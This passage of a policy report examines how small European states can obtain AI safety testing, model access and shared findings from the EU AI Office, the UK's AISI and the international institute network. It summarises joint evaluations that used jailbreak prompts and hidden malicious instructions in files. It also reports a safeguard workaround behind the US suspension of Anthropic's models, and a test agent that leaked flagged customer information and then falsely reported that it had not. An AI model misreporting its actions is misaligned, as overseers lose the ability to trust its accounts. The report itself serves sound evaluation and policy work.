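| Article 69 | Advice from the scientific panel's experts | Only for enforcing the Act, and the state may have to pay |
| Article 75(3) | Information about the model behind a high-risk AI system, within 30 days | Only what the AI Office considers relevant to whether the system complies |
| Article 84 | Product tests and technical advice from facilities that the Commission designates | Only subjects that a designated facility covers |
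| Article 88(2) | A chance to ask the Commission to use its powers over a model | The Commission can refuse, and the article sets no deadline |

These rights are most useful to a regulator with a case to investigate. Suppose the Latvian authority is examining hospital software built on an American model, and the model's developer won't answer its questions. The authority can ask the AI Office to obtain the missing information, borrow an expert from the panel to interpret it, and perhaps have one of the designated facilities test the software. Latvia would need a few good officials to do this, but it wouldn't need a laboratory.

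Latvia's cybersecurity agency would get much less help. If it needed to know within days whether a new model could break into a hospital's network, it couldn't use any of these provisions directly, because they exist to enforce the Act and most are for market surveillance authorities. Latvia's market surveillance authority could make a request under Article 88 on the agency's behalf, but only if the authority needed the Commission's help with its own tasks. Six governments hadn't chosen an authority by November 2026, so it was unclear who could make such a request for them.

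Member states also have no general right to the results. Governments should learn through the European Artificial Intelligence Board that a test is coming, but Article 92 doesn't require the AI Office to send them the findings. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. In practice, a small country may depend on the developer or the AI Office to decide whether to inform its authority.

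The confidentiality rules in Article 78 limit what officials can pass on. They require the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, and to safeguard public and national security interests. A Latvian regulator who learned of a weakness in a model couldn't simply forward the file to every hospital in the country. But the article allows warnings and exchanges between authorities in different countries. The Commission could therefore tell Latvia that a model was dangerous to a certain kind of network without revealing the developer's secrets, though it has no clear duty to do so.

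Governments also get a regular briefing at the Board's meetings. On 18 November 2026, members heard an update on the state of the technology and compared their experience of market surveillance, according to Uuk. The next meeting will probably be in early March. That gap is short enough for discussing guidelines, but a frontier model can be released and spread across Europe between two meetings. A small state needs a contact at the AI Office who will respond the same day, and the Act doesn't provide one. Officials seconded to Brussels could help, since they would know whom to call.

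According to Uuk, Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, so she presumably doesn't expect her own officials to do all the work.

### What Norway and Switzerland can expect

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can claim the rights in the table only once the AI Act applies to them. They would then have the same difficulty as Latvia in getting answers to security questions.

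According to Uuk, Norway and Finland have led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU supports. Such a body could give Norway its own access to information, without going through Brussels or London. It is still only a proposal, and the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI.

Switzerland has none of these rights, but Article 78 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed an agreement to protect it. Switzerland could negotiate such an agreement. The provision refers to regulatory authorities, so a Swiss institute without regulatory powers might not qualify, in which case the government would have to name a regulator as its partner.

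The same wording could limit what the AI Office shares with AISI, which isn't a regulator either. An EU member that relies on both would like them to share what they know about a dangerous model, but the AI Office might need the developer's permission to pass on confidential information it obtained through its legal powers. Singapore's institute would face the same problem, although its seat in the international network gives it other ways to exchange research.

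### What the British and American institutes share

Anyone can read AISI's reports and use its testing software. It is harder to know what the British and American institutes tell other governments in private. When the international network first met in 2024, its members promised to share research findings, results of domestic evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate", which leaves each institute free to decide what to share.

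Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that the two institutes ask whether a piece of information contains a developer's commercial secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more powerful models or threaten national security. If both answers are no, they would share it with the network. If either is clearly yes, they would withhold it for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. They would judge unclear cases one by one. The table shows the results.

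| Thurnherr's proposal | Information | Use to a small state |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for tests and risk management, definitions of incidents, testing software, lessons on running an institute | Learning how to test and how to read a test |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, unfinished research, forecasts, results published or shared after a model's release | Judging a model that people already use |
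| Keep from the network | Results before release, access to unreleased models, developers' secrets, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Preparing for a danger before it arrives |

Thurnherr puts the information that a small state could use most urgently in the bottom row, with good reason. If a company's unreleased results leaked from a partner government, the company might stop cooperating with AISI, which would leave everyone who relies on the institute with less information. A leak could also show criminals or hostile states which abilities to look for in a model.

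However, her proposal focuses on what is good for Britain and the United States. She expects them to gain from sharing because common standards spare their companies conflicting demands, openness earns trust, and better-informed partners can contribute to the research. Slovenia's government might accept all this and still want a week's warning that a new model could attack its power grid.

An institute that won't share a full test report could still share a short warning. Thurnherr says that future work should divide her categories more finely, and short warnings are a good candidate for a separate category. A warning such as "Expect a model that is much better at attacking industrial controllers, and patch these systems first" would reveal little that a competitor could use. AISI's public warning about Mythos shows that an institute can publish something like this while withholding the details.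 A small state would do better to ask AISI for early warnings than for complete results, which it probably couldn't interpret without specialists.

Even a generous sharing policy would cover only the network's members, so Norway and Switzerland would need separate agreements. Slovenia would depend on the AI Office to pass on what it received, subject to any conditions AISI had attached.

AISI also loses staff its partners depend on. Canal told Axios that British officials working with his company had several times left for OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less. Good pay by civil service standards evidently doesn't stop such departures. If a foreign ministry's contact at AISI resigns, the ministry may have to rebuild trust with a successor.

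### When a partner changes course

The American institute hosted the network's first meeting under President Biden. Seven months later, in June 2025, President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and changed its mission. Its new focus was American competitiveness, and it was also to oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome for American technology.

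The other members of the network had no say in this. A European government that had planned to rely on the institute's advice about American models now had a partner whose job included defending the companies that made them. CAISI stayed in the network and kept testing models, and its technical work still had value, because a measurement of a model's hacking ability can be accurate whoever publishes it. But an institute's mission affects which models it tests first and which results it publishes. In September 2025 CAISI published a long evaluation that found the Chinese company DeepSeek's models inferior to American ones in performance and security. This was useful to European buyers, but they also wanted an equally frank report on the American models.

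Other American decisions can cut off a partner. Dagens PS reports that the US government used export restrictions to stop Mythos because of the model's cyberattack abilities. The United States decided who could have the model, even if allies agreed that it was dangerous.

Britain also changed its institute in February 2025, when it replaced "safety" with "security" in AISI's name and said that the institute wouldn't work on bias or freedom of speech. This made little difference to partners concerned about biological weapons or cyberattacks, since AISI kept testing for both, but a country that had hoped for British research on discrimination by AI systems had to look elsewhere.

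EU members have more control over the AI Office than over institutes in Washington or London, where they have no vote. A regulation sets the Office's tasks, and changing them takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of Parliament and Council, as the Omnibus did in July 2026. Slovenia has a vote in the Council and members in the Parliament, though it can't block a change alone. But the law doesn't determine how firmly the Commission uses its powers. According to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had still not decided by September whether to step up AI regulation, partly because they feared the economic cost if other countries didn't follow.

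## Whether a small institute can get models, staff and secure computing

A national institute makes a small state less dependent on London and Brussels only if the institute can test AI models itself. To do that, it needs access to the models, staff who know how to test them, and secure computers to run the tests on.

A small institute could do useful work on public models. It has little chance of seeing the strongest models before release, because developers choose who tests them and the American government now influences that choice. Recruiting is hard, but a government can manage it if it pays more than its usual salaries. Computing is the smallest problem, at least for a team that tests models but doesn't train them.

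### What each kind of access allows

| Access | How an institute gets it | Tests it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | It pays like any customer | Answers in local languages, attacks on copies of local software, repeats of published tests, attempts to defeat the safeguards | The safeguards can hide what the model is able to do |
| Open-weight model | It downloads the model | The same tests, also with safeguards removed or with secret material | The strongest models are usually not open |
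| Version with safeguards removed | The developer agrees | Measuring a leading model's full ability at dangerous tasks | The developer sets the conditions |
| Pre-release access | The developer agrees | Finding weaknesses while the developer can still fix them, and warning others early | Little time, strict secrecy, and possibly a veto from Washington |

Public access is enough to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Estonian, or whether a model can break into a copy of a hospital's booking system. It is less reliable for measuring how dangerous a model could be. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards, for trusted organisations. Pulcini explains in *Cybersicurezza* that these safeguards pass sensitive requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. An institute that tested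 Fable's hacking skills as an ordinary customer might therefore be measuring Opus 4.8, and could wrongly conclude that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one.

Open-weight models avoid this problem because the developer publishes their weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with suitable computers can run them. An institute can retrain such a model to stop refusing requests. It can also use the model on secret documents without any company seeing them, and nobody can withdraw a copy the institute has already downloaded.

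In answers to parliament on 31 August, Aerdts (2026) wrote that open models come close to the most advanced ones. She added that much of a model's ability comes from the "harness", the software around it. If she is right, a small team good at building harnesses could use an open model to estimate what attackers will soon be able to do. Criminals can use open models without any company watching, which is another reason to test them. But results from an open model would be only a rough guide to what a stronger closed model can do.

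AISI gets deeper access to models. Its researchers remove many of the restrictions in public versions and tell developers what they find, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Wählisch points out that removing restrictions can expose abilities that ordinary testing would miss.

Testing before release also gives the developer time to act on what testers find. In the weeks before Fable's launch, AISI, the US government and other testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. If they had, Anthropic could have delayed the launch.

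### Who gets models before release

AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic had never left it out of pre-release testing until September 2026. The company launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access, although it had let American bodies test the model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

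AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out. But he said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI as well as Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico's sources in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", which is hard to reconcile with AISI's early tests of Astra. The White House wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British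 Testers* (2026).

This is a sensible reason for a short delay, but the partner's pre-release access is useless if the American review lasts until the launch.

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list all the models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so it isn't clear whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1. Narayan had lobbied Washington for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring it about, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

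Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, wrote that any UK AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. His reason is that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. October's agreement is some evidence against him, but ministers had to restore access that testers had previously arranged directly with the companies.

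A new institute in Dublin or Oslo would have less to offer than the UK's AISI, which has about 250 staff, nearly three years of experience and the backing of a government that is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners. There is no public sign that any small European state has pre-release access to a leading American model.

The September dispute weakens the case for relying on AISI but does little to strengthen the case for a national institute. If the US government stops American companies from sharing models abroad, Norway will lose access as well as Britain. A small state could protect itself better by learning to test public and open-weight models quickly, so that it can still learn something without early access.

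### ENISA and Claude Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September 2026, after months of talks following Anthropic's offer. The table compares ENISA's access with that of AISI and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI.

| Body | Model | Reported access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Claude Fable 5 | Tested its safeguards before release |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before release |
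| AISI | Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release |
| AISI | Gemini 4 Argon | Was testing it by 12 October |
| ENISA | Claude Mythos 5 | Was testing it by 10 September |
| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | Was testing it by 11 September |
| ENISA | Claude Mythos 5.1 | None as of 10 September |
| BSI | Claude Mythos | Had run no tests of its own by late October |

Anthropic made its offer to the Commission on 31 May. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* treated the agreement as settled, but an ENISA spokesperson told Pulcini in June that the two sides still had to agree on terms. One open question was what access Anthropic would get to EU systems through Mythos, according to Kauno diena's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*. The concern is reasonable because an agency that uses a company's model to search its own networks for weaknesses may reveal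 those weaknesses to the company.

The American export controls then interrupted the talks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing access days after Anthropic offered it, though ENISA hadn't yet been able to use the model. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 three months after selected partners received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

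ENISA was late, but it made more progress with Anthropic than the BSI did, even though Germany is the EU's largest member state. Latvia or Slovenia would probably have waited even longer if they had negotiated separately.

Techzine reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares its Mythos model with selected organisations. How much small states gain from this depends on what ENISA may tell them. Participants may use the model only for defence, but may share their findings with outside security teams and regulators. If ENISA has the same terms, it could warn the Latvian cybersecurity agency about a flaw in software that Latvian hospitals use. Latvia could also ask ENISA to test that software, which would be much easier than negotiating its own access.

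### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

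The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government hadn't published its evidence.

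Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The US government also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

Two Dutch members of parliament, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini, asked their government what it had known. Aerdts confirmed that the US government hadn't told the cabinet in advance and that no European model could match Fable or Mythos. She expected little damage to Dutch companies, since the controls had ended and good alternatives remained. She also cited independent research showing that finding software flaws often doesn't require a frontier model. But she warned that another such decision could have a different effect.

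A Dutch AI safety institute couldn't have prevented the suspension. AISI had helped to test Fable before its launch, but British users still lost access along with everyone else. A Dutch institute would also have had no right to advance notice, because the US government made the decision and even Anthropic learned of it only when the letter arrived.

An institute could have helped the cabinet judge the dispute. Dutch testers could have tried similar tasks on GPT-5.5, which was still available, to check part of Anthropic's claim that such abilities were already widespread. They could also have told hospitals and grid operators which other models would do the same work. Both jobs need a few competent people with public access to the models, and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre could employ them.

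Aerdts left it to organisations to plan for such interruptions. Under the Dutch Cybersecurity Act, in force since 15 August, operators of critical infrastructure must have a business continuity plan. If their services depend on a frontier model, the plan must cover the risk of losing access to it. A water company that uses an American model would find a tested replacement more useful than a national institute's report on why the model became unavailable.

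The two members of parliament also asked whether the Netherlands should found an institute to test frontier models. Aerdts replied that several ministries were studying the idea and expected an advisory report in September. The report is now expected in December. She said the cabinet would take into account the bodies that already advise it on AI and cybersecurity.

Some Europeans want an institute to do more than test models. Days before the suspension, Grimm argued in *Getting frontier access* that institutes could build relationships that give European security agencies reliable use of American models. He suggested running the models on isolated computers in Europe, and compared this to Britain's Trident nuclear weapons, which Britain controls but relies on the US to maintain. The US government would find it harder to switch off a model running this way, but it would first have to allow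 the model's export.

A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that mid-sized countries negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The events of June support this approach, because Anthropic wanted to restore access but couldn't until Washington agreed. An institute could advise on which models and terms matter, but the foreign ministry would have to negotiate the guarantee.

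### An institute inside a regulator

A small state might save money by putting its institute inside an existing regulator. Germany began this way, with a unit drawn from the BSI and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which enforces the AI Act nationally.

Pralle and colleagues explain how this could deter developers. If OpenAI voluntarily showed the German institute an unreleased model and mentioned a weakness it hadn't yet fixed, the BNetzA might ask the Commission to act under Article 88. Information that OpenAI had shared for research could then lead to a fine from the Commission, so OpenAI's lawyers might reasonably advise it to share less.

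Independence from regulators doesn't guarantee access, though. AISI can't fine companies and still didn't get access to Mythos 5.1. A small state shouldn't expect American companies to provide access to their unreleased models just because the institute has no regulatory powers, but giving it those powers would be foolish because the companies would have another reason to refuse.

Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the BSI and the BNetzA, and no confidential information about particular developers. This would reassure companies, but it could leave the BSI without details it needs to protect German networks. Wählisch, by contrast, worries that without a formal route from evaluation to action, the institute could do impressive research that has no effect.

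A workable compromise would let the institute warn the cybersecurity agency about any serious danger, but bar regulators from using a developer's voluntary disclosures as evidence against that developer. Germany has enough specialists to staff an institute and a regulator separately, but in Estonia the same two or three people might be the best candidates for both. Keeping the bodies apart there would mean hiring more experts or leaving one body without any.

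An institute that depends on companies' consent to test their models also needs to protect its own reputation. Wählisch notes that companies can cite government testing in their reports without revealing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was adequate. When Anthropic defended Fable's safeguards in June, it named AISI among the testers and summarised the results itself. A small institute could easily be flattered by such a mention, so before it agrees to test anything, it should insist on the right to publish its own short conclusion.

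### Pay and legal form

Most civil services pay by grade and experience, with little room to offer more for a rare skill. AISI can offer more, and it can also hire foreigners. Grimm thinks that pay, a clear mission and fast hiring matter most for attracting AI experts, and that AISI has done reasonably well on all three.

A small state can afford to pay specialists more than the ordinary scale. If it paid eight of them an extra €100,000 a year each, the added cost would be €800,000 before employer's contributions, well within the £5 million institute budget for a country the size of Finland. But the law may not allow it, and a minister would have to explain to experienced cybersecurity officials why a new colleague earned twice as much.

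In Germany the obstacle is the *Besserstellungsverbot* (ban on preferential treatment), which stops bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Bitkom wants the German institute to be exempt from this rule and, The Decoder reports, to have agile structures and secure infrastructure, so that it can test models on equal terms with their developers.

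SPRIND, the state-owned innovation company, has a way round the rule. Section 5 of its 2023 law lets it decide for itself to pay more when there are compelling reasons. Parliament reasoned that in highly competitive fields an employer has to negotiate quickly and make binding offers. An employer that has to wait while two ministries discuss an exception can lose a candidate to another offer from London.

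As Pralle and colleagues explain, public-sector collective agreements also wouldn't bind a company the way they bind a federal authority. The state would keep the task and change only the legal body that carries it out, and the state's liability for the company's debts would in principle be limited. But if Germany founded a state-owned company without a special law like SPRIND's, the institute could still be unable to match a rival's job offer.

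British experience suggests that other countries don't need to copy the company form, because AISI is part of a ministry and still pays above the usual pay scale. A government that wants six or eight specialists could add a pay exemption and a simple hiring procedure to the rules of an existing agency. Setting up a company with its own director, accounts and supervisory board for so few people would take money and time away from testing.

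Good salaries won't keep people in a badly run institute. The American centre is close to the leading companies, yet its director lost the job in April within days of being hired, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has stopped publishing its research, and its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Researchers who want to publish and work independently have little reason to join such a body.

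Small institutes also have difficulty because the best testers want to work on the strongest models, which developers prefer to share with teams that already have such testers. A new institute could first build a reputation through work that doesn't need early access, such as testing how well open-weight models can attack local infrastructure. This would take several years, and the government would have to keep funding the team before any developer offered it a model.

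### Computers and containment

Testing a model takes far less computing than training one. When an institute uses a public model through an API, the model runs on the developer's computers. The institute pays for each use and needs its own machines mainly for the test environment, such as a simulated hospital network.

The bills can still be large when AI agents work for hours or days. Anthropic made up to $100 million in usage credits available alongside Project Glasswing, according to Techzine. If the programme's original 40 or so organisations had shared the credits equally, each would have received about $2.5 million (£1.9 million), more than a third of the yearly budget of a £5 million institute in a country the size of Finland. Searching large software products for unknown flaws uses much more computing than a typical evaluation, so this is a guide to the upper end of the range. An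 institute can hardly ask a company for such credits if it is supposed to judge that company's model impartially.

Open-weight models need more equipment because the institute has to run them itself, and the largest require servers with several advanced AI chips. Pralle and colleagues mention that AISI has priority access to computing, but they don't give its cost. A small state could rent capacity or use a public facility. Aerdts describes the planned AI factory in Groningen as part of a European network that gives access to computing power, data and expertise. A Dutch team could run many of its tests there.

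Shared computers are less suitable for secret work. If a test used intelligence about weaknesses in the Dutch power grid, the team would need separate machines that outsiders couldn't reach, and staff to maintain them. A cybersecurity agency or intelligence service may already have a secure building and network, which is another reason for a small state to start its unit inside one.

Testing capable agents also requires containment and constant monitoring, as AISI's July 2026 incident showed. AISI changed its evaluation protocols after the incident, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Keeping one person on watch day and night takes about five full-time staff, allowing for holidays and illness. A team of six would have to run its riskier tests only during working hours.

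## Whether one more evaluator finds anything new

An institute that repeats AISI's tests on the same model will usually get much the same results. A new evaluator is more likely to learn something by testing a language or product nobody has covered, or by checking a result it has reason to doubt.

Institutes have run several joint tests since 2024 and found that safeguards can be weaker in some languages than in others, and that faults in a test can make a model look less capable than it is. Singapore's institute did much of this work with a small team, which is encouraging for other small states. But most of the work required native speakers and careful testers, whom a university could have employed.

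### When a second test is worth running

A second test adds value if its result could differ from the known one and the difference would change a decision.

Suppose AISI reports that a new model can break into a common hospital database, and Denmark plans to tell its hospitals to install a free patch. Even if Danish testers repeated the test and got a different result, the hospitals should still install the patch, because doing so takes little effort and AISI may be right. The Danish test would be duplication, since Denmark already has AISI's result and would act the same way whatever its own testers found.

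Replication means repeating a test to check whether its result holds. It is most useful when the first tester may be biased or mistaken and a lot depends on the answer. For example, CAISI's mission includes promoting American competitiveness, so a European ministry choosing a model for its civil servants might repeat CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. A different result could change which model the ministry buys.

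A rough calculation can help with less obvious cases. If a second test costs €50,000, has a 10 per cent chance of giving a different result, and a different result would change the decision half the time, the government pays for 20 tests on average, or €1 million, to change one decision. That may be reasonable for a contract covering a whole health service but not for a chatbot that gives library opening hours.

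A government also can't act on a result it hasn't seen. If AISI keeps a finding confidential, Latvia can still learn something new by testing the same model, even though this repeats AISI's work.

### The joint tests since 2024

In 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. They ran separate but complementary tests, so they divided the work more than they checked each other's results.

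The international network began joint tests in November 2024. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in three exercises and found no later joint exercise by October 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test that Singapore and Korea ran in 2026 without the rest of the network.

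| Date and subject | Who ran the models | Models | Languages or tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, general abilities | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| February 2025, safeguards | Singapore, with further runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Ten languages, over 6,000 translated prompts | On average, 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable |
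| July 2025, agents and fraud or data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea | One closed and one open-weight model | Nine languages, 156 tasks in each | On average, agents passed about 46% and 23% of tasks |
| July 2025, agents and cyberattacks | United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia | Two open-weight models | 119 hacking tasks, ten attempts at each | The choice of benchmark affected scores most |
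| 2026, agents and data leaks in routine work | Singapore and Korea | Two closed models and one open-weight model | 12 tasks, ten runs per model in each set-up | At best, 58.3% of runs on a set of tasks were fully correct and safe |

The early scores for Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are of little use to a hospital buying a model in late 2026, because all three models date from 2024. The findings about how to test remain more useful. They also mattered more to the network because, as AISI explains, the exercises were meant to improve members' methods.

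### Differences between languages

For the February 2025 exercise, the institutes translated a set of about 700 English prompts into nine other languages, though some translations were incomplete. Some prompts asked for help with crime, piracy or invading someone's privacy, and others tried to jailbreak the model. Native speakers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, though overall results stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. Some gaps were larger, and at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about half the time against jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best language by about 8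 per cent for one model and 14 per cent for the other.

The institutes also asked another language model to judge the answers. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. They disagreed most often when the model accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. A government that translated English tests by machine and let a model mark the answers could therefore miss the failures it was looking for.

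The results for agents were less consistent. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that asked an agent to commit fraud, or hid a malicious instruction in a file it had to read. To pass, the agent had to refuse the fraud, or ignore the hidden instruction and finish the legitimate job. One of the two models passed 35 per cent of the tasks in French and 24 per cent in English, while the other did better in English.

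Canada's team made the most useful discovery for small languages. When agents agreed to do something harmful, they often completed it in English but only partly in Farsi, because they couldn't use the tools properly in that language. The Canadians expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it. Likewise, a model may seem harmless in Estonian only because it is bad at Estonian, and the next version could be more dangerous. Evaluators would therefore need to repeat the tests whenever an important new model came out.

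The 2025 tests of safeguards and of agents' handling of fraud and data leaks included only two of the EU's 24 official languages, English and French. Testing in Dutch or Slovenian would produce results the network doesn't have, and they could matter abroad, because a criminal in London can translate a request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards.

But these exercises don't show that safeguards are weak in Dutch or Slovenian. Most of the language results came from a single run, and few people judged the answers. A small first test would be enough to show whether there is a problem worth studying further.

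### Results that depend on the test set-up

In the cyberattack part of the July 2025 exercise, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia gave agents hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the Office ran evaluations itself, so it had some testing experience before its enforcement powers began.

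Most of the changes made little difference. When the testers removed a tool, agents usually found another way to do the task. Doubling the text they could read and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), brought almost no extra successes. But one model did worse at higher temperatures, a setting that makes its output more random. Its average score on the easier benchmark fell by about 39 per cent between the lowest and highest temperatures.

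Korea also varied the temperature in the tests on fraud and data leaks and found no significant effect on safety. The two results don't conflict, because the models and tasks were different, but an institute can't assume that settings from someone else's test will suit its own.

Faults in the tests could also lower the scores. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The agents could still have solved those puzzles in other ways, but Seah and colleagues warn that the scores may understate the agents' ability. A small team could find such mistakes by reading the logs of a published test, without rerunning the whole test.

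The 2026 test by Singapore and Korea is the best evidence on replication. The two institutes agreed on 12 office jobs for AI agents, such as arranging a meeting with another company without revealing that the agent's company was thinking of suing it. Each institute then built its own version of the files, email accounts and other tools. The table shows how often the agents did everything correctly without mishandling data.

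| Jobs designed by | Model | Singapore's set-up | Korea's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The results were within five percentage points of each other in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, Model B on Singapore's jobs, they differed by 23 points because of mistakes in the work itself. The institutes still agreed about safety there, since nearly every run in both set-ups handled the data properly.

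Whether the replication was useful depends on the decision. A government that wanted the model least likely to leak data would have chosen Model B on either institute's results. But a government that wanted the most accurate model for Korea's jobs would have chosen Model B on Singapore's results and Model A on Korea's.

The two tests weren't completely independent. Both institutes used the same language model to play the user and to judge the agents, so a weakness in that model could have affected both sets of results. The institutes checked only a tenth of the runs by hand.

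### Singapore's record

The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University started in 2022 with S$50 million (about £29 million) from the government and became Singapore's AI safety institute in 2024. That money was for research on trustworthy digital technology in general, so it doesn't show how much the institute spends on testing models.

Only AISI and Singapore's institute led at least part of all three network exercises and ran models in each, according to Adan and colleagues. In February 2025, Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, wrote the instructions for the human judges and led the analysis. About 12 Singaporeans contributed to the report. The institute also published the test questions through Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched Moonshot, so the toolkit is not solely the institute's work.

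The test with Korea also produced findings that a government could use. In one run, an agent handling a refund noted that it mustn't tell the customer that the company had flagged her as a risk. It told her anyway, then reported that it hadn't. A tax office planning to let an agent answer letters should check what the agent sends, because the agent's account of it may be wrong.

Singapore has been active in diplomacy too. Its 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out priorities for safety research and has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*. These documents may influence what researchers study, but they aren't test results, and neither is the institute's memorandum with AISI.

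Singapore's record shows that a state of about six million people can lead useful international tests. It succeeded partly because it started early and focused on languages and test methods rather than a full programme on biological weapons and cyberattacks. The effect of its work is harder to judge. The February 2025 report lists lessons for developers, but there is no clear public evidence that any developer changed a model because of them, whereas OpenAI did change a model after AISI tested GPT-5.

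### Korea and Canada

| Institute | What it found or built | Meetings and agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran tests in all three network exercises, then built a set-up and six office jobs for the 2026 test | Singapore Consensus, memorandum with AISI |
| Korea | Analysed Korean answers, tested the effects of temperature and model size, then built a set-up and six office jobs for the 2026 test | Seoul Statement of 2024 |
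| Canada | Translated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi material, and helped analyse the cyberattack tests | Hosted the network in Vancouver in July 2025 |

Korea's institute quickly went from translating material and judging answers in Korean in February 2025 to running a full set of agent tests as Singapore's equal by 2026. It used Inspect, so it didn't have to build everything from scratch. Its 2025 tests suggested that larger models usually behave more safely than smaller ones, but one model was an exception that the testers couldn't fully explain.

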